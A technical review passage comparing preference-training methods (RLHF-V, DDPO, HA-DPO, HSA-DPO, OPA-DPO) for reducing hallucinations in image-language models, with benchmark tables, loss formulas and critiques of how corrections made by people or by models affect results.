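The 34.8% is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The number of responses with any error fell by about a quarter, from 109 to 81, and more than half of the final model's responses still contained an error. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 had already produced 14 of the 28 fewer responses with errors, so the corrections account for about half of the overall improvement.

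Fine-tuning on VQAv2 removed many of the number errors, as expected from a dataset with many counting questions, but did not reduce object or position errors. The entire drop in object errors came afterwards, so on this test the headline figure is due to the corrections.

The corrections account for less of the improvement on an automatic test, the full Object HalBench, in which a program looks for objects in the description that aren't in the image. Muffin had at least one in 50.5% of its responses, and RLHF-V in 12.2%. But in *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Muffin that had been trained on VQAv2 but had no preference training, and it scored 21.5%, so about three quarters of the fall came before the corrections. The human test shows a different effect of VQAv2 training on object errors, perhaps because only a third of its prompts ask for a description. Training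 on short answers may have made Muffin's descriptions less detailed, which would reduce errors most on a test where every prompt asks for a description.

RLHF-V's 12.2% is also slightly lower than GPT-4V's 13.6% on the same benchmark. However, Yu and colleagues note in an appendix that GPT-4V names roughly twice as many objects, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. As a share of all objects mentioned, errors were nearly equal, at 7.5% for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V.

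### Did the location of the errors help?

If a correction is valuable because it shows where the error is, a loss that uses the location should beat one that doesn't. DDPO, which uses it, produced 81 responses with errors out of 146, compared with 84 for plain DPO. That gap of two percentage points is smaller than the standard error of each rate, which is about four points. The gap was similar on the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, at two responses, but those questions are among the 146 prompts, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

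The breakdown by error type also doesn't show whether DDPO is better than plain DPO. DDPO had position errors in six fewer responses and number errors in four more, and the two tied on objects, the most common type of correction. There is no obvious reason why extra weight on a corrected number should make counting worse, so these differences may be noise. Putting random cropping back into the training increased errors more than removing the weights did. With cropping, 59.6% of responses had an error, six more responses than for RLHF-V.

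In the published formulas, DDPO also averages over tokens while DPO sums over them, so the weights might not have caused the three-response difference, even if it is real. The more solid result is that plain DPO, with no information about which words had changed, produced 11 of the 14 responses of improvement that followed the VQAv2 stage.

The evidence from *CHiP* is more favourable to localization. Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6, another image model, on RLHF-V's corrections. Their loss combined a DPO term on the whole response with a term on pairs of images, one of them blurred with noise. Adding a third term, a DPO loss that gives extra weight to the corrected segments much like DDPO's, cut the share of responses with a false object on Object HalBench from 9.76% to 6.08%, a difference of about 11 responses in 300. On MMHal-Bench the improvement was smaller, from 41.7% to 40.8%.

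This effect is larger than the one Yu and colleagues found, but the new term was added to the ordinary DPO term, with three times its weight, and it covers the unchanged words as well as the corrected ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from stronger preference training in general. A control with the same extra term and equal weights on all tokens would have separated this from the effect of weighting tokens unequally.

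In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the same corrections but choose which tokens to emphasise with their own method. They blur the image to find words in the chosen response that the model seems to guess from language patterns alone. Training then puts more weight on those words, whether or not an annotator changed them. It also reduces the penalty on some words in the rejected response that depend on the image, because much of a rejected description is true.

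After plain DPO on the corrections, 22.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses contained a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. With the new token weights, the figure was 17.4%. So treating tokens differently can help, but the best ones to emphasise may not be the ones the annotator edited. Zhang and colleagues did not run DDPO on the same model, which would have tested this directly.

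### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

Yu and colleagues also claim that training on corrections takes far less data than training on rankings. They trained their model on increasing amounts of their own correction data and, separately, on about 2,200 human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project. With only 200 corrected responses, the model's hallucination rate was comparable to its rate with all the rankings, and the rate kept falling as they added more corrections.

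The ratio of 11 to 1 overstates the saving in labour. With an average of 2.65 corrected segments each, 200 responses contain about 530 corrections, and finding and rewriting an error takes longer than choosing between two answers. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind LLaVA-RLHF, reports a cost of $3,000 for 10,000 rankings, or 30 cents each.

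The datasets differ in more than the type of feedback. Sun and colleagues started from conversations about images, written by GPT-4. They took the last turn of each conversation, sampled new answers from their own model, and asked crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied. In a later stage of training, they used only the first question of each conversation because they worried about false statements in the earlier turns, but the rankings came from the final turns.

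The rankings Muffin trained on compared another model's answers, and some of the preferences were about helpfulness, whereas the corrections fixed Muffin's own errors, often in the kind of long descriptions that the test would ask for. Any of these differences could make the corrections more effective, even if ranking and correcting were equally good ways to give feedback. A fairer test would have people rank two Muffin responses to each of the prompts that the annotators corrected.

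Amirloo and colleagues came close to this with a different model. They trained one copy of LLaVA-1.6-7B with plain DPO on RLHF-V's corrected pairs. For another copy, they used the same prompts and images, but the model generated new pairs of answers as it trained, and a larger LLaVA model chose the better one. The two methods did equally well on hallucinations, scoring 3.26 and 3.27 on a scale of 0 to 6 on a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge can see the image. But training on rankings did less harm to helpfulness. The model trained on its own ranked answers scored 79.7 on a helpfulness test, and the one trained on corrections scored 70.6.

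This suggests that realism may explain a good part of the data efficiency that Yu and colleagues attributed to the form of the feedback. It doesn't refute their claim, because the ranked answers, unlike the corrected ones, were the model's own.

### The corrections on other models

RLHF-V's published dataset has grown to about 5,700 pairs, with responses from several models besides Muffin. In April 2024 the project announced on Hugging Face's *RLHF V SFT* page that MiniCPM-V 2.0, a model meant to run on users' own devices, had used the data. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly apply the data to LLaVA and Qwen models.

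When LLaVA trains on corrections of Muffin's text, the rejected responses don't contain LLaVA's own errors. These experiments can show whether small, accurate edits are good training data, but they provide little evidence about the value of using a model's own errors. The exception is *CHiP*'s run on Muffin itself, where plain DPO on the larger dataset reduced the share of responses with a false object from 21.5% to 13.1%, close to RLHF-V's 12.2%. This supports the finding that the corrections work without special weights.

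To compare types of pairs, Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with plain DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several sources. In VLFeedback, the ranked dataset, GPT-4V graded answers from 12 models. The last column is the percentage of the objects in an image that the model mentions in its description.

| Training pairs | Hallucination score (higher is better) | Helpfulness | Objects mentioned |
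|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| Ranked (VLFeedback) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Injected errors (POVID) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| Injected errors (VLFeedback's best answers) | 3.33 | 86.7 | 68.7 |
| Corrections (RLHF-V) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

The corrections gave the best hallucination score, but the margin over the fourth row is negligible. For that row, GPT-4 inserted errors into answers that GPT-4V had rated highly, and the model became more helpful instead of less. The quality of the chosen response may matter here. A corrected response is still a description by Muffin or another early model with the mistakes removed, so training a stronger model toward it can make that model worse in other respects.

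Training on corrections may also teach the model to mention fewer things. Objects are the most common type of correction, and when a description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, there is often nothing to replace it with, so the natural correction is to delete it. In this experiment, the share of objects mentioned (last column) fell by more than three points after training on corrections. It rose with POVID's injected errors, where the chosen response is a full reference answer.

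A lower hallucination rate can come largely from saying less. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) examined four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of them trained on RLHF-V's data. All four named fewer kinds of objects than the original model. For three of them, making the original model stop writing earlier, so that it covered only as many of the objects as the trained version did, reproduced between 58% and 86% of the reduction in false mentions.

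The evidence is mixed on whether training on RLHF-V's corrections makes models mention fewer of the objects in an image. Fu and colleagues found that plain DPO on the corrections slightly lowered Muffin's coverage of objects on AMBER, from 48.3% to 46.9%. LLaVA-1.6's coverage stayed at 61.0% while the share of its responses with a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 38.9%, so that improvement did not require the model to leave objects out. Their full method lowered hallucination rates further but also reduced coverage, to 45.3% for Muffin and 57.8% for LLaVA-1.6.

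The benefit also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the corrections with plain DPO and roughly halved its hallucination rate on AMBER, from 44.4% to 22.6%. On MMHal-Bench the rate rose from 49% to 52%, a difference of about three answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell from 34.7% to 22.9% on AMBER, but only from 61% to 60% on MMHal-Bench. The corrections seem to help more with describing images, which AMBER tests, than with answering questions about them, which MMHal-Bench tests. Plain DPO on RLAIF-V, a dataset of preferences from AI feedback, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate to 13.4% on AMBER and 38% on MMHal-Bench, although that dataset has nearly three times as many pairs.

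*EditCaption* (2026) also uses new human corrections. It trains a model to describe the difference between two images as an editing instruction, for example about which way an object should face. As in the original RLHF-V, annotators correct the model's own outputs. They also record the type and severity of each error, and the loss requires a larger gap between the two responses when the error is more severe. DDPO used only the position of the error.

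## HA-DPO and HSA-DPO: corrections written by machines

RLHF-V relied on people to find and fix each mistake in a description. HA-DPO and HSA-DPO use models instead. Corrections then cost less, but the models make their own mistakes, which end up in the training pairs.

### GPT-4 as the corrector

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the pairs for HA-DPO, or hallucination-aware DPO, in *Beyond Hallucinations*. They started with 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have described many separate regions of each image. An image model wrote a detailed description of each image. GPT-4 then received that description and people's descriptions of the regions, but not the image. It labelled each sentence of the model's description as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and rewrote the hallucinated ones. The researchers prompted it to sound as if it were looking at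 the image.

At this point Zhao and colleagues had corrected pairs, though not minimal ones, because the prompt also asked for rewritten sentences that were detailed, smooth and readable. They then added a step that RLHF-V doesn't have: GPT-4 paraphrased the original and corrected descriptions three times each, without changing what they claimed. This gave 6,000 chosen and 6,000 rejected descriptions. GPT-4 also turned the descriptions into questions with right and wrong answers, which added about 10,000 pairs.

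### Why HA-DPO rewrites both responses

Without the paraphrasing, the chosen response is partly in GPT-4's style and the rejected one is entirely in the image model's. Zhao and colleagues worried that DPO would teach the model to prefer GPT-4's style instead of teaching it to avoid hallucinations. In their trials without this step, the model eventually lost the ability to answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence.

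Zhao and colleagues measured the damage by the share of four-word sequences in a description that were distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself. Before training, the share was 98.0% for MiniGPT-4, one of their image models. With $\beta = 0.1$, it fell to 25.9% after training on the unparaphrased pairs but only to 90.0% after training on the paraphrased ones. With $\beta = 1$, it fell to 91.8% and 95.4%, respectively. The higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and this prevented most of the collapse even without paraphrasing. They did not compare hallucination rates with and without paraphrasing, so their evidence for it concerns stability.

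Paraphrasing by GPT-4 makes the training text less like what the image model actually writes. In the paper's worked example, the image model wrote "One person is standing at the top of the slope, holding a ski pole". In one of GPT-4's paraphrases, "one individual stands upright, firmly grasping a ski pole" at the summit. The paraphrase keeps the image model's claim but changes the wording. DPO lowers the probability of particular words, so it penalises a sentence that the model would hardly ever write. Whether the model also becomes less likely to make the same claim in its own words depends on how well the training generalises.

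Paraphrasing also hides the location of the error. GPT-4 rewrote the two descriptions separately, so they differ almost everywhere. In the skiing example, the rejected versions have five or six sentences and the chosen ones two or three, so the model can also learn from the difference in length. But rewriting both descriptions with GPT-4 should remove the traces of editing that reward models seem to have picked up from RLHF-V's pairs.

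HA-DPO improved image descriptions only slightly. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper's headline result is a much larger gain on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in an image. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. But before HA-DPO training it had answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, so most of this gain came from answering "no" more often. InstructBLIP and LLaVA, which did not have that bias, each gained about one percentage point on the same questions.

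### A detector, a rewriter and a severity score

HSA-DPO, or hallucination severity-aware DPO, leaves the rejected response as the model wrote it. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, divided the corrector's work between two models. They first had GPT-4 and GPT-4V check a small set of responses sentence by sentence and label each error with its type, an explanation, and a severity of 1 (minor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (major). For example, a wrong colour might be minor, while an invented central object would be major.

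Xiao and colleagues used these labels to train an open model, InternVL, as the detector. The detector then listed the errors in new responses, and LLaVA-1.5-13B used the list to rewrite each response. They estimated that 16,000 pairs would cost $600 to make this way, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using people. In the main experiment they trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 8,000 pairs. The rewriter was therefore the same model as the policy, which may be why the method worked without a step to match styles.

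The severity scores enter the loss as a weight on the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - S\,\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

Here $T$ is the number of sentences in the rejected response and $s_j$ is the severity of the error in sentence $j$, or 0 if the detector found none. The purpose is to penalise responses with worse errors more heavily. Rearranging the expression inside the brackets shows what else the weight does:

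$$\Delta(y_w) - S\,\Delta(y_l) = S\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] + (1-S)\,\Delta(y_w)$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO gap, and the second depends only on the chosen response. A five-sentence description with one major error has $S = 3/5 = 0.6$, so the penalty on the rejected response is weaker than in plain DPO. The remaining 0.4 rewards the policy for making the chosen response more likely, much as an added likelihood term would, and so gives some protection against likelihood displacement.

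If $S$ is above 1, the second part becomes negative. A description with a moderate error in every sentence has $S = 2$, and the loss then lowers the probability of the text that the two responses share before the first edit, including anything true in it. The pairs with the worst errors therefore have the greatest risk of displacement.

### Which parts of HSA-DPO mattered

Xiao and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the share of LLaVA's responses with a false object on Object HalBench, the share with a hallucination on AMBER, and the share of the objects in AMBER's images that the model mentioned.

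| Version | Object HalBench | AMBER | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Full HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| Without severity (plain DPO) | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4V feedback without sentence-level detail | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |

Detecting errors made by far the largest difference. When LLaVA rewrote its responses without a list of errors, training on the results hardly helped. Severity weighting made a small difference of about four responses in 300 on Object HalBench. When Xiao and colleagues trained another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, on about 6,000 corrections of its own responses, adding severity weighting lowered its hallucination rate from 14.3% to 11.0% on Object HalBench, but only from 19.7% to 19.0% on AMBER.

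Xiao and colleagues did not test a different rewriter, so the experiment can't show how much the quality of the rewriting matters. It suggests that LLaVA could fix errors it could not find. But the detector gives a reason for each error, and the reason can contain the correct fact. In the example they gave to GPT-4, one reason is that the chairs are blue instead of green. The detector may therefore have supplied many of the correct facts as well as the locations of the errors.

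### How often the corrector is right

Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements on about 250 sentences describing 20 images. 88.3% of the judgements were right when GPT-4 had only the Visual Genome notes, as it did when it made the training pairs. Accuracy rose to 95.8% when people added further facts about each image.

The skiing example shows how incomplete notes cause mistakes. The image model had mentioned trees in the background and a blue sky with clouds. GPT-4 called both of these hallucinations because they weren't in the notes, and the chosen description leaves them out. GPT-4 also objected to the claim that the slope was covered in snow, then replaced that sentence with one about four skiers "on a snowy hill".

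HSA-DPO's detector was about as accurate. On a test that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, it classified 87.3% of the segments correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4V given two examples. GPT-4V caught 98.7% of the errors, but about 40% of the segments it flagged contained no error.

These rates also depend on how often the original model is wrong. With only the Visual Genome notes, GPT-4 flagged 89% of the false sentences and 12% of the true ones. Roughly half of the sentences were false, so 89% of its flags were right. If only 5% of the sentences had been false, 28% of its flags would have been right at the same error rates. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a corrector's changes will be to text that was already true.

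Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found a problem of this kind when they studied correction at the time of answering, without training. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European cardiology guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and checked them against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, for up to three rounds.

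The researchers audited all 606 of the checker's initial refutations by hand, and a doctor confirmed the genuine errors. Depending on how the system searched the guidelines, only 45% to 51% of the refuted claims were real errors. After merging repeats of the same claim, they had 59 genuine errors and 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted. (Another 26 claims agreed with a different medical source or a different version of the guidelines.)

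| Outcome of correction | Genuine errors | Correct claims wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Narrowed to a weaker claim | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Left unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The correction loop still improved the answers overall. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers contained a genuine error among the claims the checker still refuted. But the correction process introduced 17 of the 49 errors in those answers. Masimov and colleagues attribute these errors more to the checker than to the rewriter, because a rewriter has no good way to fix a claim that is already true.

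Rewriters can also damage true claims. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves evidence and rewrites long answers to agree with it. In a human check of 30 answers, the system fixed 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. When the researchers ran it on 100 true claims, a judge model rated the output equivalent to the original for 60 to 87 of them, depending on which language model did the rewriting.

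### What a wrong correction teaches

A bad correction made at answer time spoils only that answer, but one in a training pair changes what the model is likely to say in future. If the corrector changes Mary Wollstonecraft's birth year from 1759, which is right, to 1757, the rejected response contains the true year and the chosen response contains the false one. With the same starting probabilities as in the earlier example about her book, a one-unit step would cut the probability of the true year from 0.60 to 0.34, and most of the lost probability would go to answers that appear in neither response.

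A mistake like this does more harm in a minimal pair than in a sampled-and-verified pair, because the misjudged claim is the only difference between the two responses. When two samples differ in many claims, one wrong verdict may not change which of them is preferred. HSA-DPO's severity weight can increase the harm, since a false alarm that the detector rates as major counts for more than one it rates as minor.

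Narrowing a claim teaches the model to be vague. If the corrector replaces "1792" with "the 1790s", the chosen response is true but less specific. This may be a good lesson if the model doesn't know the year, but if the original date was right, the model loses a fact for no benefit.

Errors that the corrector misses appear in both responses, so plain DPO does little to train the model out of them. When $S$ is below 1, HSA-DPO's weighting trains the model to repeat them, as an added likelihood term does. Missed errors could be common, since a single run in the cardiology study flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 genuine errors.

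If someone turned the cardiology corrections into training pairs, 38 pairs would replace an error with a correct claim and 19 would have a new error in the chosen response. That is one harmful pair for every two useful ones, not counting the claims that became vaguer. The ratio would probably be better for a weaker model that makes more errors. Keeping only the claims that the checker refuted under all four search settings would help, but only 56% of those claims were actually wrong.

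### Checking and repairing the pairs

Another option is to check the finished pairs. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, did this for 8,386 pairs released by the HSA-DPO project. They showed each pair and its image to two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, and asked whether the chosen response was clearly better grounded in the image, without adding important new errors or losing essential correct content. A pair passed if either model approved it.

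By this lenient rule, 568 pairs (6.8%) failed. When the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, the number rose to 1,254 (15.0%). The true share of bad pairs is uncertain because these estimates depend on the judges, and no person audited the judges' decisions.

When a pair failed, LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the chosen response using the image, the original error labels and the judges' objections. The rejected response stayed the same, so the repaired pair still targeted the original error. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the repairs, approving 244 of 473 with the first prompt and 746 of 1,063 with the second. The researchers discarded the rest.

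They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the original pairs and on both checked sets. For the checked sets, they also changed the loss to require a larger gap between the two responses in pairs with more severe errors.

| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.0% | 35.9% |
| Plain DPO, original pairs | 8,386 | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| HSA-DPO, original pairs | 8,386 | 38.0% | 25.1% |
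| Checked without examples, new loss | 8,062 | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| Checked with examples, new loss | 7,874 | 40.3% | 26.9% |

Checking and repair brought no consistent benefit. The first checked set gave the best result on Object HalBench but not on AMBER, and the more strictly checked set did worse than the original pairs on both benchmarks. The new loss probably contributed little to these differences, because at the start of training it could increase the gradient for a pair by at most 2.5%. The data or chance is a more likely cause. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version once and did not test checking or repair alone.

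One possible explanation is that most of the released pairs were already sound, so replacing or dropping a few hundred hardly changed what the model learned overall. The judges may also have marked the wrong pairs as faulty. Severity weighting gave no clear benefit either, since HSA-DPO and plain DPO scored almost the same on both tests. This casts some doubt on the small gain that Xiao and colleagues reported, although they used a larger model and trained it for longer.

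### Correcting the reasoning before the answer

Newer image models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a false observation in that reasoning can carry over into the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) applied sentence-by-sentence correction to this reasoning. The corrector, Qwen3-VL, received the image, the question and the correct answer, which made its task easier than GPT-4's in HA-DPO. The chosen response was the corrected reasoning with the correct answer, and the rejected one was the model's original output.

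They combined these pairs with several other techniques. Before preference training, they fine-tuned each model on shortened versions of its own reasoning. During preference training, they added rejected responses that the model wrote after they hid parts of the image or gave the model a misleading prompt. They also used an anchor to keep the chosen response from losing probability.

The full method reduced the share of image captions containing a false object in all five models tested, by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for Orsta-R1, from 40.7% to 35.3%. Without the deliberately provoked errors, the model's rate was 37.0%, so about two thirds of the improvement remained with the corrected pairs, the shortened reasoning and the anchor. Without the anchor, the rate was 37.7%.

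## OPA-DPO: are corrected responses still on-policy?

The quality of the corrector limits how well HA-DPO and HSA-DPO work. In January 2025, Yang and colleagues argued that even a perfect corrector would not be enough, because corrected responses are off-policy even after a minimal edit, and DPO therefore can't learn them. Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), first uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the corrections to make them more probable, then applies DPO.

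With the extra step, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 34.7% to 11.6%, while DPO alone reduced it to 22.6%. The theoretical argument for the step is weaker than this evidence, at least for small corrections.

### Can DPO learn an unlikely correction?

In the objective behind DPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model:

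$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is a sum over every possible response. It goes to infinity if the policy gives a response some fixed nonzero probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, which Yang and colleagues call Fact 1. They conclude that a policy trained on this objective can never learn a chosen response that the reference model gives almost no probability.

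The limit is correct, but real corrections don't reach it because the softmax function gives every token, and therefore every response, some probability. The divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference probability. If the trained policy gives a response a probability of 1%, its term in the sum is 0.18 when the reference probability is $10^{-10}$ and only 2.3 when the reference probability is $10^{-100}$.

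For a minimal edit, the penalty is small. In the Wollstonecraft example, moving each logit by three units raised "1792" from 0.02 to 0.49. The divergence at that token is about 1.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.16. The optimum of the objective shows whether the reward can outweigh it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward. Suppose the corrected response earns one unit more than the original, so that under DPO's preference model people prefer it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the corrected response over the original by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The reference model made "1792" 30 times less likely than "1796", but the optimal policy makes it about 730 times more likely.

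A long rewrite is harder to learn. If the corrector replaces 40 tokens, and each new token is 60% as likely as the one it replaces, the new text starts out about 750 million times less likely than the old. With $\beta = 0.1$, one unit of extra reward still leaves it 34,000 times less likely. A stronger preference could close the gap, since a correction that people prefer 99% of the time gains a factor of about $e^{46}$. How much the KL penalty hinders learning therefore depends on the size of the edit, the strength of the preference and $\beta$. In general, the divergence at the optimum is at most the gain in reward divided by $\beta$ (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026, *Style-Debiased DPO*).

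Yang and colleagues also argue that training fades out too early. Each pair's gradient is multiplied by a factor that starts at 0.5 (apart from $\beta$) and shrinks as the gap grows. They expect the first update on an off-policy response to widen the gap so much that this factor drops toward zero while the response is still too unlikely for the model to produce.

This is plausible for long rewrites. With $\beta = 0.1$, if each of 100 tokens becomes 35% more likely, the gap grows by 30 and the factor falls to 0.05. The problem is much smaller for a single date. When "1792" has reached a probability of 0.49, the gap at that token is 6 and the factor is still 0.35.

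Later papers repeat the argument in other forms. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) claims that the implicit reward of an off-policy response goes to infinity because the reference probability in its denominator is close to zero, and that this cancels the gradient. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator is initially just as small. The ratio therefore starts at 1 and the implicit reward at zero, however unlikely the response is.

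Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that after an off-policy update, a hallucinated token keeps its lead over any correct token except the one in the training example. A corrected pair is meant to teach that one token, and it also directly lowers the hallucinated token's probability. In the Wollstonecraft example, if "1790" starts at 0.10, the lead of "1796" over it shrinks from 0.50 to 0.18 in the first step.

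### Two hundred heavily revised responses

Yang and colleagues also tested their claim directly. They measured the average log probability per token that each model gave the revised versions of 200 responses that GPT-4V had changed substantially. Plain DPO hardly changed these averages, but OPA-DPO clearly raised them.

They then measured how far the models' next-token predictions diverged along the same 200 texts. The table shows the average KL divergence per token.

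| Models compared | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO and the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| SFT only and the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| SFT followed by DPO and the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| SFT followed by DPO and the SFT model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The full method moved the 7B model more than nine times as far from the original as plain DPO did. But the largest per-token divergence in each response still averaged only 2.3 for the full method, against 0.4 for plain DPO. So a model can learn to give these corrections more probability with a modest, finite divergence from the original.

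The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. DPO moved both models slightly less after SFT than before it, but it should have moved them further if SFT had removed a barrier that kept DPO from learning the corrections. Most of the movement came from SFT, which may be partly because the learning rate peaked at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT, twenty times the peak of $10^{-6}$ for DPO.

The 200 responses are also the cases where the argument is most likely to hold, because Yang and colleagues chose them for how much GPT-4V had changed them. The measurement therefore can't show whether plain DPO would fail to learn a correction of one or two words.

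### How OPA-DPO works

The model first samples a response to each of 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V then receives the image, the prompt, the response and a second answer that Yang and colleagues call the ground truth. This answer is the preferred response from the RLAIF-V dataset. A model judge selected it, so it can also contain errors, and Yang and colleagues tell GPT-4V in the instructions that it may be incomplete or incorrect.

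GPT-4V scores each sentence of the sampled response from 1 (totally wrong) to 4 (correct) and labels the type of error. It rewrites the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible and may add a sentence if something essential is missing.

Some revisions go beyond minimal corrections. In the paper's example, LLaVA described a man playing a video game in a living room with a potted plant. GPT-4V changed the plant to a vase with flowers and, "for clarity", added that it stood on the mantel. It also added a sentence about a Christmas tree and other decorations that LLaVA hadn't mentioned. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4V's feedback on this image contains hallucinations.

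OPA-DPO then runs two passes of SFT on both the revised and the ground-truth responses. The resulting model becomes the starting policy and the reference model for DPO, so the KL penalty now measures distance from a model already trained on the corrections.

SFT makes the chosen responses more on-policy and the rejected ones less so. The original model wrote the rejected responses, so by the time DPO starts, some of them contain mistakes that the model no longer makes.

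The DPO stage uses a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPA-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IF}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Anc}}$$

The language correction term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}$, contains two DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_{\text{GT}}) - \Delta(y_{\text{Gen}})]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_W(y_{\text{Rev}}) - \Delta_W(y_{\text{Gen}})]\big)$$

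where $y_{\text{Gen}}$ is the model's sampled response, $y_{\text{Rev}}$ is GPT-4V's revision and $y_{\text{GT}}$ is the ground-truth response. Only the revision forms a corrected pair with the sampled response. $\Delta_W$ is the usual shift in log probability, except that each token is multiplied by a weight for its sentence.

The image focus term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IF}}$, trains the model to assign the chosen response a higher probability with the original image than with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked. The anchor term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Anc}}$, rewards the model for making both chosen responses more probable than they were after SFT, which counters likelihood displacement.

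### What SFT and DPO each contributed

The table shows hallucination rates on AMBER and Object HalBench, and the share of objects mentioned on AMBER.

| Training | AMBER | Object HalBench | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: none | 34.7% | 55.7% | 51.6% |
| 7B: SFT only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 52.8% |
| 7B: DPO without SFT | 22.6% | 23.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B: SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 47.9% |
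| 13B: none | 31.8% | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| 13B: SFT only | 21.4% | 31.3% | 54.1% |
| 13B: DPO without SFT | 27.5% | 32.7% | 50.4% |
| 13B: SFT, then DPO | 12.8% | 16.3% | 48.3% |

The combination is clearly best, but DPO without SFT still more than halved the number of the 7B model's responses that contained false objects on Object HalBench. Plain DPO hardly changed the likelihood of the heavily revised texts, so the model must have improved in some other way, perhaps by becoming less likely to repeat the rejected errors.

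If SFT makes the corrections learnable, DPO should reduce errors more after SFT than without it. For the 7B model on AMBER, DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 percentage points without SFT and by 11.6 points after it, so the effects of the two steps were roughly additive. Relative to the rate before DPO, the reduction was larger after SFT (50% against 35%). The 13B results fit the theory better, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points without SFT and 8.6 points after it. But on Object HalBench, DPO lowered the rate by fewer points after SFT than without it for both models.

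Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found in *OViP* that each step reduces hallucination on its own. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on data from the OPA-DPO project. On their version of Object HalBench, the share of responses with a false object fell from 51.4% to 20.6% with SFT alone and to 26.6% with DPO alone.

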